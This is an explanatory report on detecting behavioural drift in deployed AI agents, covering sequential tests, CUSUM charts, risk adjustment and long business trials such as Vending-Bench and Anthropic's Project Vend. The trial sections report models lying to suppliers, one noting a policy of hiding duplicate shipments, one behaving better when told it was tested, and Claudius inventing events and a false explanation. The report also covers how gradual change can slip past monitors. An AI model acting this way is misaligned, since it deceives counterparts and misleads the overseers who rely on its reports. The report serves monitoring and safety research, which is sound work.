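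In one experiment, they increased the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere from 52% to 88%. The program identified the right question without being given it, and was only slightly slower than a detector that knew the true change in advance. They also tested notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, from 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than monitors that tracked a measure fixed in advance. The adaptive monitors also produced a useful description of the change, which was that doctors made fewer edits to restructure the notes or cut unnecessary material after the update.

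The program adds up bets that start at every point in the stream, so its guarantee is weaker than the one for the shop's test. A limit of 20 ensures only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 items. The limit would have to be 3,600 to ensure an average wait of at least 3,600 items, the number of reviews in 180 days. The guarantee is also approximate, because it depends on the calibration set being large enough.

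A change in the text also doesn't mean that the agent has changed. If the shop monitored whole conversations, a batch of faulty kettles would set off an alarm. The auditor could reduce this risk by monitoring only the agent's written reasons for its decisions on one kind of claim. The researchers caution that a question suggested by a language model may detect something that accompanies the real cause rather than the cause itself.

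### Tests within one run

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies similar mathematics to a single episode. A second model, called a verifier, scores the agent's work after every step. E-valuator estimates how many times more likely those scores are in a failed run than in a successful one, and stops the run when this ratio exceeds a limit calibrated on earlier successful runs. In the shop, it might stop a refund at step four, before the agent pays the customer.

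The researchers tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. On questions that require facts from several documents, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, it caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 31% of good ones. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of good ones. But the advantage over simpler methods may be small. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score was competitive with E-valuator and caught bad runs earlier.

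E-valuator predicts whether this refund will go wrong, but it does not test whether the agent decides differently than it did two months ago. If the agent's failure rate rose from 2% to 5%, E-valuator would probably stop more runs, but somebody would have to track the number of stopped runs over time to notice the increase.

### Conditions for trusting an alarm

Sadhuka and colleagues found that the simple 1/α rule is unreliable when researchers estimate the probabilities behind the bets. A version that relied on Ville's inequality exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate on two of the datasets. The shop avoids this problem as long as its 2% standard comes from the owner's policy. If the auditor estimated it from 4 violations in 200 baseline decisions, the true baseline rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. If the true rate stayed at 3% throughout, the auditor would have about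 an even chance of wrongly reporting drift. The auditor can review more baseline decisions or leave a margin. Li, for instance, counts a fall in scores as evidence only when they drop more than 0.05 below their estimated baseline (on a scale of 0 to 1).

The auditor also has to fix the standard, the definition of a violation and the alarm limit before seeing the decisions, but can change the bets along the way. For example, after five violations in 100 decisions, the evidence stands at 5.1, and the auditor may bet on a rate of 8% from decision 101 onwards. The auditor cannot recalculate the first 100 decisions with the new bet, because it was chosen after seeing their results. Restarting with a new dollar every month brings back the problem of repeated tests. Over six months, the chance of a false alarm could reach 26%, unless the auditor raises each month's limit from 20 to 120.

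Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains that a deployed model's interactions are rarely independent because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops. The shop's test can tolerate some dependence, but only if an agent within the standard has no more than a 2% chance of a violation at each review, given everything the auditor has already seen.

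Suppose the identity-checking tool fails at random on one day in ten, causing violations in 20% of that day's decisions, and there are no violations on other days. The average rate is exactly 2%. But four violations among 20 reviews multiply the evidence by 24, so a bad first day would be enough to raise an alarm. If the owner cares about the long-run average, the auditor should bet once a day on the day's share of violations, multiplying the evidence by

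1 + 10 × (share of violations − 0.02)

A bad day with a share of 20% now multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and a clean day multiplies it by 0.8. The average is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair again. But the test now takes about 15 days to detect a steady rate of 5%, instead of nine.

**Imperfect reviewers.** If the reviewer catches 90% of violations but also marks 2% of clean decisions as violations, an agent with a true violation rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.02 × 98% ≈ 3.8%. The evidence against the agent then grows on average, and the auditor will falsely accuse it after about 660 reviews.

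Subtracting the reviewer's average error is only a partial solution. In work on automated judges, Ameur and colleagues show that error rates can depend on what an agent does, for example how long it takes over a task. When they corrected four simulated agents' scores with the same average error rates, one agent's score was still off by 24.5 percentage points on average. They recommend that people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts. The corrected score for each episode is

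judge-based estimate + (human verdict − judge-based estimate)/chance of a human check

where the second term counts only if a person checked the episode. With a 10% chance of a check, each correction counts ten times, to represent the nine similar episodes that nobody checked. This reduced the largest bias to below 0.3 points, and the corrected scores can feed directly into an e-process. It assumes that the human verdicts are right.

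A judge can also change during the deployment. To detect this, Li has the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of examples already labelled by people. The agent can't affect those examples, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. The shop could check its human reviewers in the same way, by slipping old claims into their daily sample.

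A valid test can also miss a problem if it relies on data that are easier to collect but don't show the problem. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a system that learns to exploit its offline tests. Random audits at a rate of 40% detected this in 96% of runs, while a sequential monitor that relied on existing experiment data detected it in 1.7%.

An auditor who tracks ten measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, could have a combined risk of about 40% if the measures are independent, and up to 50% otherwise. Multiplying the limit for each measure by the number of measures, from 20 to 200, brings the combined risk back to 5% or less. Because evidence grows exponentially, the higher limit delays an alarm only moderately. When the true violation rate is 5%, an alarm takes about 325 reviews instead of 184.

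In Li's simulations, separate tests for each topic detected a slight fall in quality on only one topic, despite their higher limits. Pooling all claims into one test avoids those higher limits, but the pooled test never detected the fall, even when an expensive judge scored 30% of the items.

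## Detecting when an agent's behaviour changed

When the refund agent starts approving more borderline claims on day 61, the shop wants to find out soon, and later it will want to know which day the change happened. These are separate statistical problems. Online detection runs during the deployment and uses only the decisions made so far to try to raise an alarm quickly. Retrospective dating uses the finished record to search for the change point, which is when the pattern of decisions shifted.

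An online method has a false-alarm interval, which is the average time until it raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and a detection delay, which is the time between a change and the alarm it triggers. A stricter alarm limit lengthens both, so having fewer false alarms means slower detection. An e-process limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole deployment, while the charts below only keep false alarms far apart on average. With an average of one false alarm a year, a 180-day deployment still has a 39% chance of at least one.

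### Shewhart charts

The engineer Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in manufacturing about a century ago. To make one for the shop, the auditor calculates the average and standard deviation of daily approvals over the baseline period, which are 20 and 4. The auditor then draws limits three standard deviations above and below the average, at 32 and 8, plots each day's count, and investigates any count outside the limits.

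An unchanged agent produces a count outside the limits on about 0.27% of days. Once the average has risen to 26, the upper limit is only 1.5 standard deviations away, and about 6.7% of days exceed it. The average wait is one divided by the daily chance:

false-alarm interval = 1/0.0027 ≈ 370 days

detection delay = 1/0.067 ≈ 15 days

The delay varies widely by chance. One time in ten, the shop would wait more than a month.

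These figures assume that the daily counts follow a normal distribution, which is continuous. Real approval counts are whole numbers, so it matters whether the auditor investigates a count that falls exactly on a limit. If each of 100 claims had an independent 20% chance of approval, the false-alarm interval would be about 550 days for an auditor who investigates only counts below 8 or above 32. Also investigating counts of exactly 8 or 32 would shorten it to about 250 days.

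A Shewhart chart is slow to detect a shift of this size because it tests each day separately. Nine days in a row with 24 to 31 approvals would not trigger an alarm, although an unchanged agent would almost never produce such a run. Some users add rules about runs of high or low points, but *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, warns that these rules also make false alarms much more frequent.

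### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 E. S. Page published a chart that adds up small deviations from day to day. It is known as the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Each day the auditor takes the deviation from the baseline average in standard deviations, subtracts a fixed allowance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the auditor sets it to zero. With an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 5:

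total today = max(0, total yesterday + (approvals − 20)/4 − 0.5)

Multiplying everything by 4 makes the shop's arithmetic easier. Each day, the auditor adds the day's approvals to a running total, subtracts 22, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 20. To detect a fall in approvals, the auditor keeps a second total, adding 18 and subtracting the day's approvals.

Here is how the upper total might develop around the change on day 61, starting from zero:

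| Day | Approvals | Approvals − 22 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 58 | 25 | +3 | 3 |
| 59 | 17 | −5 | 0 |
| 60 | 23 | +1 | 1 |
| 61 | 27 | +5 | 6 |
| 62 | 24 | +2 | 8 |
| 63 | 30 | +8 | 16 |
| 64 | 22 | 0 | 16 |
| 65 | 25 | +3 | 19 |
| 66 | 28 | +6 | 25 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth day of the new pattern. No single day crosses the Shewhart limit of 32.

The allowance subtracts two approvals a day on average, which keeps the total near zero while the agent is unchanged. A CUSUM uses the same kind of evidence as Wald's test, but it resets negative totals to zero, so a long run of good days can't delay a later alarm as it did in the previous section.

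The textbook chapter and the run-length tables from the software company SAS make it possible to compare the two charts, again assuming normally distributed counts:

| Average approvals a day | Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart chart: days to an alarm | CUSUM: days to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 22 | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 24 | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 26 | 1.5 | 15 | 6 |
| 28 | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
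| 32 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects the shop's change more than twice as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for very large shifts, such as an agent suddenly approving 32 claims a day. Many factories run both charts, but if the shop did so without widening any limits, it would get a false alarm roughly every 200 days.

Raising the CUSUM's threshold makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only slightly. At a threshold of 4, the false-alarm interval is 168 days and the delay in detecting the shop's change is 4.75 days. At 5 the figures are 465 and 5.75 days, and at 6 they are 1,277 and 6.75. Each extra unit of threshold adds one day of delay because, after the change, the total grows by an average of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 a day. The false-alarm interval grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit.

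The allowance determines which shifts the chart detects best. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures (Bourazas, 2026), recommends half the size of the shift that matters. For a shift of exactly that size, no other chart with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter delay. An allowance of 0.75 would therefore suit the rise from 20 to 26. With a threshold of 3.75, the delay is still about 5.7 days, but the false-alarm interval rises to 688 days. But this chart would take 66 days to detect a rise to 22, while the chart in the table would take 38. An auditor who doesn't know how large the change will be might reasonably keep the smaller allowance.

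All these figures also assume that one day's count is independent of the next. But if a supplier ships faulty kettles, the shop may get extra valid claims for two weeks. In an example from Bourazas, half of each observation's deviation carries over to the next, and a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38. The usual remedy is to predict each day's count from earlier days and chart the prediction errors.

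The auditor can chart any measure recorded at regular intervals. Xie suggests refusal rates, corrections by people, and error rates for particular groups of users. The shop could also rerun the same borderline claims every week and chart the pairwise disagreement, to detect a loss of consistency that doesn't change the approval rate.

### Finding the date in a finished record

When a CUSUM raises an alarm, it also gives a rough date for the change, which is the day after the total was last at zero. In the shop's table that is day 60, one day too early. The average count from then until the alarm estimates the new level, which is 179 approvals in seven days, or 25.6 a day.

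This date can be much further from the real change. In an example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the average rises at observation 8 and the alarm comes at observation 12. The rule dates the change to observation 2 because the total was last at zero at observation 1. A few high values before the real change had kept the total just above zero.

A retrospective method can compare every possible date. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, describe a common approach, which divides the record into segments and looks for the division with the lowest

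cost of all segments + λ × penalty for the number of change points

The cost measures how badly a single pattern fits each segment. For daily counts, it can be the sum of the squared differences between each day's count and the segment's average. The penalty is necessary because any extra division improves the fit at least slightly, even if the counts vary only by chance. A larger λ results in fewer change points.

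For a short demonstration, take only the ten days in the shop's table. Without any division, the sum of squared distances from the average of 24 is 142. These are the results for five possible change points:

| First day of the new pattern | Average before | Average from that day | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 22.0 | 24.5 | 132.0 |
| 60 | 20.3 | 25.6 | 84.4 |
| 61 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 82.0 |
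| 62 | 22.2 | 25.8 | 109.6 |
| 63 | 22.5 | 26.3 | 108.3 |

Day 61 fits best, but day 60 is almost as good. Day 60 had 23 approvals, halfway between the old average of 20 and the new one of 26, so it could belong to either pattern. Ten days would also be too few to prove that anything had changed, so a real analysis would use the whole record.

Even with a long record, this method finds the exact day of a 1.5-deviation shift only about half the time, though it comes within three days about 90% of the time. For a shift of 0.5 deviations, the 90% range is about a month either way. Waiting for more data hardly narrows the range, because only the days close to the change help to date it. More specific data help much more. If the auditor counts only borderline claims, the shift is from a daily average of 9 to 15, or about 2.4 standard deviations, and the 90% range shrinks to one or two days either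 way. An audit report should give this range along with the best estimate, especially if people are likely to dispute the date, as they did with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in early 2026.

The choice of λ can also change the result. Costa and colleagues tested 12 methods on records of software speed from Oracle, SAP and MongoDB. Fourteen experts had marked suspected changes in 1,500 of these records. Optimal tuning improved the methods' F1 score, which penalises both missed changes and false alarms, by 28% on average. An auditor who tries several settings after seeing the refund record could therefore choose the one that gives the date they prefer. Reading a chart by eye doesn't remove the problem, because the researchers found some subjectivity in the experts' judgements, although the experts mostly agreed.

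*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, narrows down when its software's speed changed. Mozilla tests only some versions of its code. If speed changes between two tested versions, its system goes back and tests the versions in between several times until it finds the one responsible.

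The shop could do something similar by replaying archived claims. Suppose the date range is day 58 to day 64, and the decision log shows a new prompt on day 59 and an update to the order-lookup tool on day 60. The auditor can run the same 200 borderline claims with each change applied separately and see which one raises the approval rate. This works only if the shop can restore the old configuration. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, or the agent's memory from day 58 no longer exists, the auditor has to rely on the dates alone.

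### Adjusting for case mix

The charts described so far would also raise an alarm over the faulty kettles, which increase approvals from 20 to 26 a day without any change in the agent. Monitoring surgeons presents the same problem, because a surgeon who takes on sicker patients will usually have more patients die. Since the 1990s, statisticians have dealt with this by comparing the observed number of deaths with the number expected for those patients.

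For the shop, the expected number comes from the approval rates in the baseline period:

expected approvals = 0.80 × valid claims + 0.05 × invalid claims + 0.30 × borderline claims

The expected number of approvals is 20 on an ordinary day and 26 during the kettle problem. Both match the average number the shop observes, so the gap between observed and expected approvals averages zero. When the agent drifts on day 61, the expected number stays at 20 and the gap averages 6. The auditor can run a CUSUM on this gap instead of on the raw count. Adjustment also removes some of the daily variation. The gap has a standard deviation of about 3.3, compared with 4 for the raw count, so the alarm comes after four or five days instead of six.

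Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, showed how much this adjustment can matter. They studied 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998, 6.6% of which ended in death within 30 days. They used the first two years of data to model each patient's risk of death from a standard score based on factors such as age, diabetes and kidney function. The estimated risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

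They then charted the later operations of particular surgeons. Trainees had a death rate of only 2.5%, and an unadjusted CUSUM signalled in early 1995 that they were doing better than their colleagues. The signal disappeared after adjustment for case difficulty, because the trainees had operated on easier cases. An unadjusted chart for one experienced surgeon signalled too many deaths in late 1994, and that signal also disappeared after adjustment. Without the adjustment, the hospital might have copied the trainees' methods and investigated the experienced surgeon for no reason.

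Steiner and colleagues also improved on the simple gap by scoring each case according to how surprising the outcome was. To detect a doubling of the odds, a case with a baseline chance p scores

ln(2/(1 + p)) if the event happens

−ln(1 + p) if it does not

In the shop, the event is an approval. An invalid claim has a 5% baseline chance of approval, so approving one adds 0.64 to the total, while approving a valid claim, which has an 80% chance, adds only 0.11. In the surgical data, this scoring detected a doubling of the odds of death after an average of 215 patients, compared with 485 for a CUSUM of the simple gap. Both charts gave a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or roughly every nine years at that centre. The shop handles 9,600 claims in 96 days, so it would need a higher threshold to keep false alarms acceptably rare.

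This scoring assumes the odds change for every kind of case. The refund agent changes only on borderline claims, while the valid and invalid claims continue to pull the total down. After day 61, the total grows by about 1.3 a day for all claims, but by about 2.5 a day for borderline claims alone. The shop should therefore chart each kind of claim separately as well as all claims together, with higher thresholds to allow for the extra charts.

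A chart of the running gap is easier for managers to understand than a total of logarithms, but without limits it can hide changes. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, plotted the running gap and coloured the stretches that a CUSUM identified as abnormal, from its last zero to the alarm. They applied the chart to 45 surgeons in Lyon. One surgeon had 2.5 fewer serious complications than expected over 145 operations, but the CUSUM found two stretches of unusually poor results, with about five excess complications in total, and three unusually good stretches.

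The shop can report its own alarm in the same way. From day 60 to day 66, the agent approved 179 claims, 39 more than the 140 the auditor expected. At $50 each, the extra refunds total $1,950, which means more to the owner than a CUSUM total of 25.

Risk adjustment depends on the quality of the information behind it. Steiner and colleagues warn that their model left out factors such as lung disease, and that surgeons who assess their own patients' risks could exaggerate them and always appear to do better than predicted. The same could happen if the refund agent sorted its own claims. After an update, it might begin to label pulled threads as "valid" and approve them. The expected number of approvals would rise along with the observed number, and the chart would not show the drift. A separate reviewer should sort at least a random sample of the claims.

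The time between false alarms can also change with the case mix, even on an adjusted chart. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery and found that false alarms became less frequent as the average risk score rose. If the kettles change the shop's case mix for months, the auditor should recalculate the threshold.

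### Fixed and moving baselines

All these charts compare the agent with a baseline from the start of the deployment. That is a problem if the agent is supposed to learn. A shopping assistant should recommend different products in June than it did in January, but a fixed baseline can make this look like drift. The auditor can instead use a moving baseline, recalculated from recent data such as the last 30 days.

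Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested both kinds of baseline on a simulated group of agents. To chart written answers, they put the same questions to every agent at each time step and used a language model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar answers have similar numbers. They then measured the distances between all the agents' answers at all the time steps. They used these distances to map the agents, then reduced the whole group's position at each step to a single number, which changes if the group's answers change.

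The simulation had five agents and 50 questions. Forty questions had permanent answers, and the other ten had answers that changed from time to time, like "What is the weather today?" Each agent started with a different share of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others. When the agents could not replace old memories with new ones, they looked perfectly stable on the map, but their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

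Agents that could update their memories were much more accurate, but their position on the map kept moving. Helm and colleagues calculated fixed limits from steps 100 to 300, and the group of agents later crossed them repeatedly even though nothing was wrong. A fixed baseline can't distinguish useful learning from harmful drift, because both move the agents away from where they started. Recalculating the limits from the previous 200 steps removed most of these false alarms.

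The moving baseline has a different weakness. After a sudden, lasting change, new data gradually replace the old data in the baseline. Once no old data remain, the new behaviour is the baseline, and the chart is no more likely to raise an alarm than before the change. Suppose the refund shop uses a Shewhart chart with a 30-day moving baseline. By day 91 the baseline average is 26, and there is only about an even chance that the chart raised an alarm before then.

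A gradual change is harder still to detect, because the baseline moves with the agent. In the simulations, the chart clearly detected an agent that suddenly started giving bad answers, but largely missed one that changed slowly. Helm and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that a harmful change can escape a chart with a moving baseline if it is gradual enough. A CUSUM does not solve this if its baseline also comes from recent data. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitoring method can accept all legitimate learning and still catch every harmful change.

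The conjecture remains unproved, and the simulated agents were much simpler than a refund agent because they only answered questions from memory. The proof also assumes independent measurements, which the simulation did not produce. The researchers made their map from the whole record, including later steps, so a live version would need a map based on an earlier reference period. The basic problem also occurs outside language models. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns, 1998) adjusted the expected number of deaths in heart surgery for recent performance. Two years later, Steiner and colleagues pointed out that such updating could hide small, gradual changes.

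### Using both baselines

The shop can keep both a chart with a moving baseline, which is good at showing sudden changes in an agent that is learning, and a chart with a fixed baseline, which shows how much the agent has changed in total. If only the fixed chart raises an alarm, the agent may have changed slowly, or the moving chart may have missed a sudden change and absorbed it into its baseline. The auditor can use the retrospective method to look for the date of a change, then read claims from before and after it.

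After an alarm, the auditor may want to reset the CUSUM's total to zero, as Cordier and colleagues do, so that it can detect the next change. Resetting the total doesn't change the baseline. If the shop's baseline stays at 20 approvals a day, an agent that still approves 26 will set off another alarm about six days later. If the software automatically adopts 26 as the new baseline, the alarms will stop even if nobody has found the cause.

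A person should therefore review the change before anyone replaces the fixed baseline. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent expert examine the cases behind an alarm, since the chart can't identify the cause. The shop's reviewer would read the new approvals, check the decision log and ask the owner whether the extra refunds are welcome. Meanwhile, the shop could send borderline claims to a person, which is one of the responses Xie suggests.

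Besbes and colleagues found that 12.5% of 3,912 groups of alerts at Mozilla in one year were false and another 31.2% remained unresolved. One false alert took an engineer about four working days to investigate. Looser limits would save some of that work, but the system was already missing changes, so engineers had added alerts by hand to 6.8% of the groups.

If the reviewer finds a fault, the shop should repair the agent and keep the old baseline. It can also start the CUSUM at half its threshold instead of zero, in case the repair hasn't worked. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this shortens the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.35 observations, while the false-alarm interval falls only from 465 to 430.

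If the owner accepts the change, the auditor can calculate a new baseline from days after the change point and record the reason. The auditor should still keep the original baseline for comparison, because small changes can add up. The owner might accept a rise of two approvals a day at each of three reviews, but would never have agreed to a rise of six at once.

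## Long trials in simulated businesses and a real shop

The charts in the previous section leave out how the refund agent's decisions affect its later work. If it refunds $50 for a jumper with a pulled thread, the shop has less money, the agent may save a note that pulled threads qualify, and the customer may tell friends, who then send in their own claims. Replaying archived claims doesn't show these effects, because every run starts from the same state. In a long trial, researchers put an agent in charge of a real or simulated operation for weeks or months, so that its decisions affect the money, memory and customers it has later.

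Small businesses suit these trials because a bad order in week two can still tie up cash in week ten. The final balance is an easy way to score an agent, but *AutoVend* (2026) points out that it reveals little about why the agent succeeded or failed. An auditor therefore needs the record of the agent's decisions.

### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location. It finds wholesalers by searching the web, orders by email, and tells a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A formula sets how much the simulated customers buy based on price, weather, variety and the day of the week. The agent sees only the most recent part of its history, but it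 can save notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the agent's cash plus its unsold stock, valued at cost.

They ran each model five times:

| Model | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

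One person who did the same task for five hours finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better on average, but it sold nothing in at least one run. In its best run, it tracked the stock of each product and noticed that sales rose on weekends.

Most failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to restock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived, and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. But in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as theft and wrote to the FBI. In another, o3-mini typed out the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of using them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a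 delivery email and started selling again.

The model, instructions and tools stayed the same throughout each run, but the history the model read before each decision changed. It now included the model's own wrong conclusion.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that full memory explains the failures. Across nine models, the correlation between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped was only 0.167. This is weak evidence, because removing one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to 0.81. The timing supports their view better, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory was full.

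### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the task to a full year, which takes 3,000–6,000 messages, and scores models only on their final bank balance. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The best models no longer break down as the 2025 models did. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline.

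Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest average in mid-November 2026, at $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese media account of the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times the leading model's average.

Results still vary between runs. On a September version of the leaderboard, Andon Labs reported averages of $11,182 ± $2,094 for Claude Opus 5 and $10,937 ± $1,181 for Claude Opus 4.7. The $245 difference is too small to show which model is better.

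The balance also doesn't show how an agent earned it. For Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), researchers read the models' emails, notes and reasoning. They counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in view or its reasoning showed it had invented the number. All three models lied to suppliers. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the false price, so the lie raised the score.

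Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. A note like this can turn one decision into a rule for the rest of the year. An auditor should therefore keep dated copies of an agent's memory, because the final version may not show when a rule first appeared.

Another problem with simulations is that models can now recognise them. Claude Fable 5.2, which finished twelfth with $9,628, wrote that it remembered the benchmark's paper. It suspected, partly correctly, that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It cautiously placed small orders, missed bulk prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution.

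There is also some evidence that the same model acts differently when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The result is tentative and comes from one task. If it holds more widely, a year of good behaviour in a simulation would be poor evidence of how the model would behave in a real shop.

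### The first month of Anthropic's shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. It kept notes because its full history was too long for the model to read. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

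The shop lost money, mostly through pricing. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without checking the cost and sold the cubes at a loss. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

Claudius also gave discount codes to customers who asked for them, and let others use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. One employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since staff made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. An auditor who relied on its announcements, rather than charting the discounts it actually gave, would have recorded a change of policy when discounting had dipped briefly at most.

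On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons, to sign a contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried many times to email Anthropic's security team.

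Claudius then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where the security team explained that someone had modified Claudius to believe it was human, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to employees and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how it ended.

The episode lasted about a day, so it was a temporary departure rather than drift, and a chart of weekly sales could easily have missed it. It also shows why the harness should write the decision log instead of the agent, because anyone who reconstructed events from Claudius's own notes would have found a plausible but false explanation.

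### Changes in the second phase

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up to *Project Vend* describes a more successful shop. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and check prices in a web browser. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its promised waits grew longer, but both became more realistic.

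Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled that of store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused.

An auditor who charted only discounts would have reported a large improvement. In an invented example, a shop gives 100 discounts of $3 and 10 refunds of $12 in a month, for a total cost of $420. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the shop gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which still cost $420. The auditor should therefore also chart the total value that an agent gives away.

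The fall in discounts is also hard to attribute to the agent because, as Anthropic notes, employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. This changed the mix of cases the agent faced, so the auditor needs the share of requests it granted as well as the number of discounts. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions at various times, with no clean break between phases, so the overall improvement in profits has no single identifiable cause.

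Some weaknesses remained. Cash and Claudius sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their prompts. They were also ready to sign a contract fixing January's onion price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius accepted an employee's unsupported account of a vote on the chief executive's name, then announced that another employee had become the actual chief executive.

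### What the simulation and the shop each revealed

The original Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula. They could buy less if a price was too high but could not argue for a discount, so Claudius's most persistent weakness, giving in to such arguments, could not have appeared there. Real customers also learned from one another, and one joking request for a tungsten cube started a trend. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real machines in company offices by that summer. Lessons from these machines led Andon Labs to add dishonest suppliers and refund demands to the second benchmark.

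The simulation's advantage is that researchers can repeat it. In five runs from the same starting conditions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results ranged from a good profit to no sales at all. The 31 March episode in Project Vend comes from a single run, so nobody can tell how often a similar month would include one like it.

The results of a trial also depend on who the customers are. Anthropic lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who set out to break it. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The test shows what determined customers can do, but not how quickly an agent would change with ordinary customers.

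A newer trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, uses real money from the start and has agents invent and run their own online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Three days is too short to judge a new business, let alone detect drift.

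### Time until the first departure

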